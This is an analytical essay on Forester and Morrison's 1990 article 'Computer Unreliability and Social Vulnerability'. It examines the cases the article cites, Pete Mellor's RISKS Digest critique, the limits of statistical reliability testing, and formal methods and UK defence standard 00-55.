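# "Computer Unreliability and Social Vulnerability" by Tom Forester and Perry Morrison (Futures, 1990)

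## What did the article say, and which failures did it report?

"Computer Unreliability and Social Vulnerability" is a thirteen-page article that Tom Forester and Perry Morrison published in June 1990 in *Futures*, an English journal of forecasting and planning. Forester worked at Griffith University and Morrison at the University of New England, both in Australia. They argued that digital computers are inherently unreliable, that industrial societies were coming to depend on them, and that nobody should yet trust them with work in which a failure could kill people. That year they also published a book, *Computer Ethics: Cautionary Tales and Ethical Dilemmas in Computing*, with Basil Blackwell in Oxford and MIT Press in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The article also relies largely on cautionary tales.

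*A insegurança do computador e a vulnerabilidade social*, the December 1991 Portuguese translation of Forester and Morrison's article, kept the English abstract and the bibliography. The fullest account from the time of publication came from Pete Mellor of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London. On 31 August 1990 he posted a synopsis of the article and a separate critique in the RISKS Digest (1990), an online forum on computer-related risks moderated by Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International. Mellor agreed with much of the article but tried to keep his opinions out of the synopsis, which is the source for the individual failures discussed below.

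### From dependence to vulnerability

Forester and Morrison start from a claim they adopted from others, that industrial societies rely more and more on technology and so suffer more when it fails. Social vulnerability here means a society's exposure to serious harm because it depends on technology that can break down or be attacked.

Forester and Morrison argued that computers had spread everywhere, yet people knew little about how they failed, except that they did so all too often. They thought the cause lay in the machines themselves. A digital computer is a discrete-state device, which means it jumps between separate internal states, while an analogue machine varies continuously. They held that this makes a digital computer prone to total failure, in which the whole system stops working, where another kind of machine might keep partly working. They also held that computers are too complex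 to test thoroughly before use. On their account, a society becomes more vulnerable as it relies more on computers. They reviewed the remedies that computer scientists were proposing, judged none of them adequate, and recommended keeping computers out of life-critical applications, where a computer's failure can kill.

"Life-critical" was Forester and Morrison's own term. Engineers more often say "safety-critical", and they disagree about which systems it covers. In the same issue of the RISKS Digest, Mellor and Martyn Thomas, of the software firm Praxis, argued over whether it covered a flight simulator used to train crews in emergency procedures. Mellor reserved the term for systems whose failure results in catastrophe, and thought the link between a bad simulator and a crash was too weak to count. Thomas replied that a crew trained to do the wrong thing will do it under stress, so the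 training causes the deaths. If anything that can contribute to a hazard is safety-critical, a ban on computers in such systems would cover far more than it would under Mellor's definition.

Reliability is defined more precisely, as the probability that a system will not fail, or depart from its required function, for a given period of operation under given conditions. Forester and Morrison left out the word "not" when they quoted this definition. Mellor noticed the omission and took it for an obvious misprint.

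### Where the thesis came from

By 1990 official bodies had been worrying about dependence on computers for more than a decade. The bibliography lists two publications by SARK, Sweden's vulnerability committee: *The Vulnerability of Computerized Society* (1978) and a volume of considerations and proposals (1979). It also lists a report of a 1981 OECD workshop that stressed dependency on computers, and a 1984 European Community study of the "information conscious society". Lance Hoffman and Lucy Moran brought the theme into the computer security literature in 1986 with "Societal vulnerability to computer system failures", a title similar to Forester and Morrison's.

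In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. In such systems, he argued, serious accidents will happen however careful the operators are. Perrow was already arguing that failure is built in, but he attributed it to the organization of high-risk technologies in general, such as nuclear plants.

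Morrison came to the subject by writing about nuclear war. His "An absence of malice: computers and armageddon" appeared in the journal *Prometheus* in 1984, and the 1990 article also cites Alan Borning's "Computer system reliability and nuclear war" (1987). The phrase "computer unreliability" was already in use by 1985, when the second issue of the RISKS Digest, *RISKS-1.2*, listed a "Madison Paper on Computer Unreliability and Nuclear War" in its contents.

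Forester and Morrison argued that "previous writers" had failed to single out hardware and software failure as a cause of trouble. This seems a little strong, since their own bibliography includes Perrow and Borning. They could fairly claim to have combined the idea that failure is inevitable in digital computers with the older worry about dependence.

### Cables, a fire and Exxon's tapes

The article opens with a series of disasters, several of which had causes other than software. In November 1987 somebody sabotaged telephone cables in Sydney. The bibliography lists a front-page story about it from *The Australian* of 23 November, headed "Saboteur tries to blank out Oz". In November 1984 a fire broke out in the Setagaya telephone office in Tokyo. For this event the bibliography lists a 1988 study of the social and economic effects by Naruko Takanashi and colleagues. Mellor's synopsis gives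 no figure for the cost of either event. Other entries in the bibliography cover similar incidents. A stray rodent halted Nasdaq's computers in December 1987, and a laid-off worker sabotaged an encyclopedia in 1986.

The Exxon case is easier to check because a reader copied a *New York Times* story about it into *RISKS-FORUM Digest Volume 9, Issue 1* (1989). Mellor's summary dates the loss to July 1989, when someone overwrote the company's files on the Alaskan oil spill. In the *Times* story, Kenneth Davis, a computer operator at Exxon's Houston headquarters, said he had accidentally destroyed computer copies of thousands of documents. A federal court had ordered Exxon to preserve them, and the company faced about 150 lawsuits over the spill. The loss came to light on 7 June and Exxon dismissed Davis the next day, so July is when newspapers reported the loss, not when it happened.

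It is unclear how much was lost. Exxon's spokesman said the company's lawyers believed other copies existed. Davis said the tapes held the only complete copy of what had passed through those systems, and blamed his superiors for failing to safeguard them. Either way, this was a human mistake that poor backup may have made worse. It is a good example of dependence on computer records, but not of computers being inherently unreliable.

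### The false alert of June 1980

Forester and Morrison attributed most hardware failures to faulty chips. Their example was the false missile alert of June 1980 at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

The alert certainly happened. In *Computer Disasters*, Neumann (1983) drew on *Software Engineering Notes*, the newsletter he edited, to list false alarms that sent crews running to their aircraft between 3 and 6 June 1980. The same entry records fifty false alerts at SAC during 1979. Neumann later extended the list, and the version in *Illustrative Risks to the Public* (Neumann, 2000) includes an account by Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, in which the alert of 3 June showed 2,200 missiles. Neither list names a chip as the cause, and the 1983 version puts the false alarms under "system", which is separate from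 its headings for software and for hardware and software together. The lists therefore support the event and its date, but don't confirm Forester and Morrison's diagnosis.

### Software: a bank and an estimate

Forester and Morrison attributed most computer malfunctions to software. They drew their examples from the armed forces, spaceflight, air traffic control, medicine and finance, and also cited projects that had run far over budget.

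One of the two cases that Mellor called famous is the "Bank of New York disaster" of November 1985. In *Dark Side of Computing*, a lecture for a computer club, Leahy (2023) says the failure occurred on 20 November in the bank's program for tracking government securities transactions and cost $5 million. A lecture given nearly four decades later is weak evidence, though the month matches Mellor's. Mellor also uses "$5 million" as a sample cost when he suggests how Forester and Morrison might have sorted their cases, and he may well have had this failure in mind.

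The largest sum in the catalogue is an estimate that software failures cost British industry 900 million US dollars a year. Mellor's synopsis attributes the estimate to reports by Price Waterhouse and Logica. The probable source is a June 1988 trade-press article by Roger Woolnough, which is listed in the bibliography and quoted at length in RISKS Digest's *RISKS-FORUM Digest Volume 7, Issue 31* (1988). The Department of Trade and Industry had commissioned a study from each firm, but only Price Waterhouse estimated the cost of failures. Logica compared civil and military standards for software quality and found little difference in substance.

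Price Waterhouse's figure was also narrower than "the cost to UK industry" suggests. It covered software that British firms produced and sold on the open market, but not imported software, software that companies wrote for themselves, or indirect costs that Price Waterhouse couldn't quantify. The firm called its estimate conservative, so Forester and Morrison were, if anything, understating the cost.

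Price Waterhouse did the study to find out whether managing software quality was worth the money. A quality system would cost a typical supplier with 50 to 100 employees an extra $360,000 to $450,000 a year. Cutting total failure costs over a system's life by 10 to 15 percent would justify that expense. If only the supplier's own costs and benefits were counted, the cut would have to be 35 to 40 percent, which the firm thought "possible, but far from certain". It also found that most customers would not pay more for software just because the supplier had used a quality system. This supports Forester and Morrison's case more than the headline number does, because it gives a commercial reason for unreliable software to persist even where people know how to improve it.

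### "Mariner 18"

The other famous case is the loss of a spacecraft called "Mariner 18", which probably never existed. According to NASA's *Mariner Missions to Mars*, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built ten craft named Mariner between 1962 and 1973.

The story of the missing NOT predates the article. Neumann's 1983 list has the entry "Mariner 18: abort due to missing NOT", with a reference to *Software Engineering Notes* for April 1980. That issue also printed at least one other story that had passed through several people. In *Famous Bugs*, an online post, berry (1983) recalled that Neumann had printed a tale about the F-16 fighter's software that he got from Earl Boebert, who had heard it from Mark Groves at the Pentagon. In July a reader at Singer-Kearfott wrote in, worried that people would wrongly conclude that the flight software had a bug. The Mariner item may have reached Neumann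 in the same way. Forester and Morrison cite several issues of the newsletter, but not that one, so they presumably got the story indirectly. Maner (1996) later repeated it as fact in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*

"Mariner 18" could be a slip for Mariner 8, which failed during launch in May 1971, but NASA doesn't mention a missing word in its account of that failure. It could also be a garbled memory of Mariner 1, whose loss did involve a missing symbol. The computing historian Paul Ceruzzi worked out what happened to Mariner 1, and Neumann quoted his explanation at length in *RISKS-FORUM Digest Volume 8, Issue 75* (1989), a year before the article came out.

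Mariner 1 lifted off for Venus on 22 July 1962. Two radar systems helped guide its Atlas booster. The Rate System measured the rocket's velocity, and the Track System measured its distance and angle from an antenna near the launch site. Correcting for a 43-millisecond difference in their timings required smoothed velocity data, which used an average instead of the raw readings. A bar over a symbol indicates an average, and somebody had left out the bar in the handwritten guidance equations.

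During the launch, the Rate System's hardware failed. The Track System could have handled the ascent alone, but because of the missing bar, the computer processed that system's data wrongly and calculated that the velocity was fluctuating. The rocket was climbing smoothly, but the computer sent corrections that made its flight erratic. A range safety officer then destroyed the rocket. The same flawed program had guided several earlier launches in the Ranger series with no ill effects.

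The documented loss therefore required both a hardware failure and a programming error, so it is hard to classify as either. It also shows how one accident can produce several stories. In 1985 a contributor to the RISKS Digest recalled an internal company memo that blamed the loss of Mariner 1 on a period typed in place of a comma. Neumann's list from 2000 connects that kind of error with Project Mercury, where it turned up in software from earlier suborbital missions. The list describes Mariner 1's missing bar and, a few lines later, an $18.5 million Atlas-Agena rocket lost to a missing hyphen. These two entries very likely describe the same accident, because Mariner 1 flew on an Atlas-Agena and Leahy gives its cost as $18.5 million.

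### Julie Engle

In the last case in this part of the article, Julie Engle died after an automated dispensing machine prescribed an overdose of painkiller. Forester and Morrison presented the machine as a fairly simple artificial intelligence system and asked what might happen with the far more complex ones that people were then planning.

The case is hard to assess because Mellor's summary doesn't show what caused the overdose. An overdose from such a machine could come from a fault in its program, a wrong entry by staff, or a hospital's failure to watch the patient, and only the first would make the case evidence about software. The source is probably a report in *The Australian* of 8 September 1987, which is listed in the bibliography. Its headline, "Dispute over drug death", suggests the facts were disputed. It is also unclear what made the machine "AI".

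Engle's death leads into the article's closing questions about responsibility. If a patient dies on the operating table because of faulty software, is the programmer guilty of manslaughter, malpractice, or neither? How has the computer industry, almost alone, managed to sell products without guaranteeing them against failure? In 1985, a contributor to the RISKS Digest had similarly asked who would use a diagnostic program if doctors were blamed for a wrong diagnosis, and who would write one if its author were blamed.

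### What the catalogue can support

Mellor thought the article retold an enormous number of incidents, some of them beside the point. He took the main point to be that faults which designers introduce by accident had become one of the most important reasons why complex systems fail, and he entirely agreed with it. But sabotage, fires, malicious changes to data and broken wires are not design faults, and the authors hadn't clearly separated them. He suggested classifying each incident by application, cause, effect and cost. The cases above come out roughly like this (the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Black Hawk helicopter crashes, which the authors used to explain how digital systems fail, are left aside):

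| Case | Application | Cause | Effect | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setagaya, 1984 | Telephones | Fire | Burnt cables | No figure in the synopsis |
| Sydney, 1987 | Telephones | Sabotage | Damaged cables | No figure in the synopsis |
| Exxon, 1989 | Company records | Operator's mistake | Lost data | Possible loss of evidence |
| SAC, 1980 | Missile warning | Chip failure, per the authors | False signal | Scrambled crews |
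| Bank of New York, 1985 | Banking | Program fault | Failure in tracking transactions | $5 million |
| "Mariner 18" | Spaceflight | Missing NOT, per the story | Aborted mission | Event doubtful |
| Julie Engle | Medicine | Unclear | Overdose | One life |

Only one row looks like a solid case of software failure. I think Mellor's objection is right, but it damages the claim that digital computers are unreliable by nature much more than the claim about social vulnerability. A fire at a telephone exchange is not evidence that computers are unreliable, but it cuts off the people who depend on the exchange just as a bug would. All of these cases therefore bear on social vulnerability, and Mellor himself said that a study of social impact must not ignore such causes.

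Walter Maner, a philosopher of computing, objected to collections like this on different grounds. He granted that the reports by Forester and Morrison, among others, leave little doubt that computers have been involved in real catastrophes, but he asked whether anyone gets a balanced view of social responsibility by going through "the profession's dirty laundry". He argued that horror stories teach people what to avoid without giving them anything to imitate, and may put students off their own profession. Most are rare and extreme, so they seem remote from daily work, and many had unintended causes, which makes them a poor guide to deliberate action. Maner was asking what could justify computer ethics as a field of study, so most of his objections apply more to the companion book than to the article, though his point about rare and extreme cases applies to both.

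A collection of cases can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and a well-documented case can show how it happens. Ceruzzi's account of Mariner 1 explains how an error can remain harmless in a program through several launches until some other part breaks, which statistics would not have revealed.

If a group of systems runs for *T* hours in total and fails *n* times, its estimated failure rate is *n*/*T*. The article's catalogue gives only a selection of the failures and no information about *T*, so the same dozen disasters could come from a thousand computers or from ten million. The count of failures is also unreliable, because close to half of the article's sources are newspaper, magazine and trade-press items, and the press prefers spectacular failures. Neumann wrote that his own list consisted mainly of publicly reported cases, that he knew of others that had never been made public,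 and that a few entries were of questionable authenticity. Such a list misses some failures and counts others twice.

The fifty false alerts at SAC in 1979, about one a week, are closer to the kind of failure rate Forester and Morrison needed, because they cover a single command over a single year. They had no such rate for computers in general, so their claim that computers are inherently unreliable has to rest on their account of how digital systems work.

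## Are digital computers inherently unreliable?

Forester and Morrison argue that digital computers are inherently unreliable because they can fail totally and because testing them thoroughly is impossible. These are separate arguments. A light switch, for example, can also fail totally, but anyone can test it in a second.

### One wrong state

Mellor's synopsis in the RISKS Digest gives the reasoning behind the first argument. A digital computer has billions of possible internal states, and each depends on the one before it, so a single wrong state can cause sudden erratic behaviour or total failure. An analogue device has infinitely many states, but because most of its behaviour is continuous, it seldom jumps from working perfectly to not working at all.

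A fault in a single binary digit can change a number slightly or greatly, depending on which digit it affects. In eight binary digits, the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last digit changes it to 4, but flipping the first changes it to 133. In an analogue gauge, a small disturbance usually causes a small error.

Forester and Morrison called these failures "catastrophic", and Mellor complained that they didn't make clear at first whether they meant that the failures were sudden and unpredictable or that the consequences were appalling. He preferred to call a sudden, unpredictable failure a "wild failure", however much harm it does. A wild failure in a word processor may waste somebody's afternoon, while an overloaded bridge can fail in a well-understood way and kill many people. The discrete-state argument is only about whether computers fail wildly, not how often they fail or how much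 harm they do. Forester and Morrison illustrated the argument with two cases that were catastrophic in both senses.

### The Therac-25

The Canadian company AECL built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

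In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron beam, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but because the program cleared a flag too early, it checked for edits only during the first part of that time. She made her correction after the program had stopped checking but before the magnets were set, so it changed the screen and the turntable that shaped the beam, but not the beam's own settings. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, while the console displayed an underdose. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient at the same clinic, and both men died.

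A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, and it closely fits the discrete-state argument. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. To keep it above zero, the program added one to it on every pass through a set-up routine. But the variable was one byte long and could not go higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment, so the program skipped the check and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in the wrong place. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL repaired the fault by giving the variable a fixed value instead of adding to it on each pass.

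Both faults were also very hard to find by testing. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration pointed out that each accident required the operator to act within a very narrow time window, and that the machines had run for thousands of hours without trouble. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there.

The Tyler fault, which killed two people on the Therac-25, was also present in the older Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, and traced this to their unusual ways of editing. The fault was only a nuisance there because the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. AECL did not duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

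The Therac-25 is an awkward example of total failure because the machine kept running and did the wrong thing. The case is good evidence for wild failure. Total failure would have been the better outcome, since the Therac-20 kept its patients safe by shutting down.

Leveson and Turner also considered Forester and Morrison's conclusion. They wrote that if software error is *the* cause of such accidents, the only ways to prevent them are to build perfect software or to use no software in these systems. They called both conclusions "overly pessimistic" and recommended designing systems so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. They added that the Therac-25 was unusual, because they thought most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left out or mishandled some situation, rather than from coding errors. A wrong requirement can do the same damage in an analogue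 machine, so the discrete-state argument probably explains only a minority of accidents.

### The Black Hawk crashes

The other case is much weaker. On 8 November 1987 the *Boston Globe* ran a Knight-Ridder investigation of the US Army's Black Hawk troop helicopter, which a reader copied into the *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1987). Five Black Hawks had dived into the ground since 1982, killing 22 servicemen. Investigators told the reporter, Mark Thompson, that they believed radio waves from antennas and radars had entered the wiring and produced false commands. The Army officially attributed three of the crashes to mechanical causes and left two unsolved. But that August it had warned pilots that flying near microwave antennas could cause "uncommanded attitude changes", in which the helicopter might pitch or roll by itself.

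The Army denied a link between radio interference and Black Hawk crashes. In the Los Angeles Times story *Ordinary Radio Waves Allegedly Can Knock Down Combat Copter*, Pentagon spokesman Phil Soucy said it could not connect "a single death or a single incident" to interference. He called the helicopters "susceptible" but "not vulnerable". In March 1988 he told UPI that the worst effect in tests had been a swing of four or five degrees in the rear stabilator, which a reasonably trained crew could easily correct. He blamed human error for about 80 percent of Black Hawk crashes, but acknowledged that nobody had found the cause of one that killed three soldiers in March 1986.

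Neither side had proof. Interference leaves no trace in the wreckage, many of Thompson's sources were anonymous, and the Army had a motive to downplay the problem because it considered better shielding very costly. Forester and Morrison nevertheless reported interference as the cause, and Mellor accepted that. In August 1990, *World Press Review* printed a short summary of their article that mistakenly reported 22 fatal crashes instead of five crashes with 22 deaths. Morrison corrected the mistake in the RISKS Digest.

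Even if the investigators were right, it is unclear what the crashes show about digital computers. Thompson described a movable rear wing and a hydraulic system that ran on tiny electric signals, but didn't mention a digital computer. Mellor thought that probably only a digital fly-by-wire system would fail wildly under interference, but he gave no evidence that this had happened. The Navy ordered a heavily shielded version, which Thompson said could fly safely close to radio towers.

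### Are analogue machines any better?

A week after Mellor posted his critique, contributors to the RISKS Digest (1990) were arguing about whether analogue systems deserved their good name. Martin Ewing of Yale listed their problems: they drift with temperature, pick up noise, go out of calibration, and can saturate and lock up. The failure of one component can change the output as drastically as a digital fault. Their "advantage", as he put it, was that they had no software, though they had circuit designers instead of programmers. Someone else had argued that digital systems inherently have a greater range of catastrophic effects, and Peter da Silva replied: "Like the Tacoma Narrows bridge?" (The bridge, in Washington State, twisted itself apart in the wind in 1940.)

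Forester and Morrison claimed only that *most* analogue behaviour is continuous, so they could allow for these exceptions. But accidents tend to happen in exceptional conditions, when an engineer can't assume that an analogue system will still behave smoothly.

Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, doubted that it made sense to ask which generic type of system is more reliable. People can build a simple or an absurd device for the same job out of any kind of part. Her example was the cartoonist Rube Goldberg's pencil sharpener, which requires a kite, moths, a burning pair of trousers and a woodpecker. It can fail in many ways, but it also has an emergency knife, so it may be more likely to sharpen the pencil than an ordinary sharpener with no backup.

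She still saw good reasons to prefer older technology in critical systems. She would rather use components with known failure modes and rates than ones that might fail less or more often, with no way to tell which. Engineers had reused and perfected mechanical and analogue designs over long periods. Wear is easier to detect than a design error, and a spare part usually protects against wear, whereas a second copy of a faulty program gives the same wrong answer. And because extra functions seem easy to add in software, people demand more of them, which makes design errors more likely. Most of these disadvantages of digital systems come from what engineers know and how they behave, and could change with experience.

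The discrete-state argument is strongest as a point about evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that engineers can often make a physical structure stronger than it needs to be and trust it under normal loads, because it behaves continuously and they know what stresses it. Software usually has no comparable margin to add, because it fails under particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. Littlewood and Strigini didn't think this justified going back to hardware, since a pure hardware version of an equally complex system may be just as hard to check.

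### Too many states to test

Forester and Morrison illustrated their second argument with a system that monitors 100 signals, each either on or off. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ input combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. They multiplied this by an assumed 10⁴ paths through the program and got 1.27 × 10³⁴ internal states.

Even without multiplying by the number of paths, testing every input combination at a billion tests a second would take 1.27 × 10²¹ seconds, or about 4 × 10¹³ years, which is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

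Mellor agreed that exhaustive testing is impossible, which was already well known, but he found the arithmetic unconvincing. A program doesn't generally take a different path for every combination of inputs, so multiplying the two numbers isn't valid. But the state also depends on how far along its path the program has got, so the true number could be even larger than 1.27 × 10³⁴. He thought the trouble was that Forester and Morrison had never defined "internal state".

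The number of states also cannot by itself explain why digital systems are hard to test, because analogue devices have infinitely many states and are often easier to test. They are easier because they are continuous, so a test at one setting gives some evidence about nearby settings. In a digital system it may not, as with the Therac-25's counter at 255. The second argument, about the number of states, therefore depends on the first, about discontinuity.

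It also leaves out sampling. A pollster doesn't need to ask every voter, and the sample size needed barely depends on the size of the electorate. Mellor's main reply was that testers who choose a realistic sample of inputs can become reasonably confident that a system has met its reliability target, but only if the target is not too high.

Sampling measures how often a program fails, which can be very different from how many faults it has. Forester and Morrison quoted Mellor's view that many rare bugs may be more acceptable than a few frequent ones, and took it as confirmation that programming is a "black art". Mellor, who credited the point to Bev Littlewood, saw no logical connection between it and their conclusion. He considered measuring reliability a step towards making programming an engineering discipline.

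### What a sample can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λt*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than *λ*, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing it. Setting *e*^(−*λt*) to 0.05 gives a *t* of about 3/*λ*. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives this rule and replaces the 3 with 4.6 for 99 percent confidence.

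| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Civil aviation uses the last target for catastrophic failures, though it may look excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they didn't consider the target unreasonable.

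They reached a similar result with a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the test results. If the observer starts out knowing nothing and the program runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of a thousand more. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must either observe a billion such hours first or start with a very strong belief that the program is reliable.

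Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. Just waiting for one failure would take about 10¹⁰ hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and testers could rarely afford more than ten.

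They did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could work through enough inputs in 16 days. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and slower systems usually need longer to process each one.

Removing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem either, because large faults show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. One command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined had been tested for 22 times its mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, as Forester and Morrison warned, and testing can rule that out only with another long run without a failure.

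Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are difficult and separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong.

These results support Forester and Morrison on testing, but they don't show that computers are unreliable. A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can establish this before it is used. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Mellor agreed that existing methods could neither produce ultra-reliable software nor measure its reliability, but he thought that modest reliability was enough for many applications and that engineers could already achieve and measure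 it.

Even for modest claims, Ladkin and Littlewood require that testers detect every failure and that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. They describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS, the satellite navigation system. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with no jammer nearby would not have revealed the problem.

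### Answers since 1993

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their earlier paper and thought its basic message still held. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was now doubtful whether the simulation, and the program that judges the answers, could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Meanwhile, the targets had become harder to meet. The protection system for a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ each time it had to act, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

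One way around the limit is to estimate the probability that a program has no faults, because a program without faults never fails. If the evidence justifies 90 percent confidence that a program has none, there is at least a 90 percent chance of no failures over the life of a whole fleet, and testing only has to address the remaining 10 percent. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to check a theory of this kind. The hard part is justifying the 90 percent. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

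Another approach reduces the amount of sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with symbolic reasoning, which can determine the program's behaviour for a whole region of inputs at once. Sampling then covers only the remaining regions, and the method bounds the overall failure rate. This directly answers the 2¹⁰⁰ argument, because one piece of reasoning can cover an enormous number of combinations. The method still depends on knowing or estimating how often each kind of input will occur.

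Self-driving cars are a recent example of the problem. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers, which is about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo, which runs such cars, had claimed 20 million miles at the time. A large fleet can cover the distance, but mostly by carrying people before its safety has been shown. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which a company puts cars on the road in stages and uses their safe operation so far to justify the next stage. This limits the early risk, but the evidence still comes from use on real roads, so it can't satisfy anyone who wants proof beforehand.

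## Should computers be kept out of life-critical work?

If testing can't show that a program is safe enough, the assurance has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from the way people write programs. Mellor's synopsis in the RISKS Digest lists four kinds of remedy in programming practice that Forester and Morrison considered and found inadequate.

### Four ways to write better software

Structured programming means building a program from a few simple patterns, such as loops and either-or choices, instead of letting it jump from any line to any other. It went together with high-level languages, in which programmers write something closer to algebra than to machine code. The second remedy was better programming environments, with tools that record each version of a program and control changes to it. Forester and Morrison thought that neither would bring the "order of magnitude" improvement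 they considered necessary. Mellor reports no measurements behind this judgement. Even a tenfold improvement would only turn a program that fails once in 10,000 hours into one that fails once in 100,000, far short of civil aviation's one in a billion.

In formal verification, the most ambitious remedy, engineers write a precise specification of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. Forester and Morrison objected that this worked only for small programs. They also thought the result should be called a "proof of relative consistency", not a "proof of correctness", because it doesn't cover situations that the specification's writers didn't foresee.

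Suppose the specification for a railway crossing requires the barrier to be down whenever the track sensor detects a train. A proof can show that the program obeys this rule in every possible state, which testing cannot do. But if the sensor breaks, a train can still arrive with the barrier up, even though the proof remains valid.

They were right about this, and Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, linked defective specifications to many serious failures. But their point counts only against relying on proofs alone. Anyone trying to prove that the Therac-25 always checked its turntable before firing would have found the counter that returned to zero.

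The last remedy was better management of people. Mellor records no specific objection to it, though Forester and Morrison complained that programming was unregulated and that programmers were not required to have any minimum education.

All four remedies are ways to write software with fewer faults. The list includes no safeguard like the Therac-20's protective circuits, which kept patients safe even though the software was faulty.

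### Draft standard 00-55

Forester and Morrison expected some change from the UK Ministry of Defence, which had issued 00-55, a draft standard for safety-critical software, in May 1989. Tim Sainsbury, a defence minister, had told Parliament in April that the ministry started work on the standard because no adequate one existed (Hansard, 1989).

Sean Matthews of the University of Edinburgh summarized the draft from memory in an issue of the RISKS Digest that Forester and Morrison cite. Developers would have to specify all code formally, check it with at least rigorous mathematics, and provide any formal proofs in machine-readable form for others to check. The draft also banned several common practices: multiple processors, memory allocation while the program runs, optimizing compilers, and all interrupts except a regular clock signal. (An interrupt makes a processor pause its current task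 to handle an event, so interrupts greatly increase the number of orders in which operations can happen.) In effect, these bans reduced the number of states a system could be in.

Matthews liked the direction but called the draft "too fast and too soon". He thought it was naive about what formal methods could achieve and impossibly restrictive, since nobody would build a fly-by-wire aircraft under such rules. He added in passing that perhaps nobody should build one. He also noticed that the draft didn't require anyone to verify the compiler or the processor, so a fault in either could still make a proved program fail.

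The ministry had left open how far it would make formal methods compulsory. After a first release that *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes as controversial, it issued 00-55 as an interim standard in 1991. Bradley (1993) confirms in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* that the interim version mandated formal methods.

According to Mellor's synopsis, Forester and Morrison also reported that the US Department of Defense was doing nothing similar. Nancy Leveson corrected this in the next day's RISKS Digest (1990). The department's system safety standard, Mil-Std-882B, had required formal analysis of software safety since the early 1980s, and a separate standard had covered nuclear systems for four or five years. She thought that 00-56, the British draft on hazard analysis, demanded less than its American equivalent. She acknowledged that whether the American work counted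 as similar depended on the meaning of the word. 00-55 concentrated on proving that code met its specification, while the American rules required engineers to analyse how software could contribute to an accident. Forester and Morrison had overlooked this kind of analysis, which doesn't depend on perfect software.

### The recommendation and the questions

In the abstract, Forester and Morrison say without qualification that computers should be kept out of life-critical work, but in the conclusion they add a condition. There they advise against giving computers such work for the time being, and would allow it later "only if reliability improves dramatically". This amounts to a moratorium, though they do not specify how much reliability would have to improve to end it.

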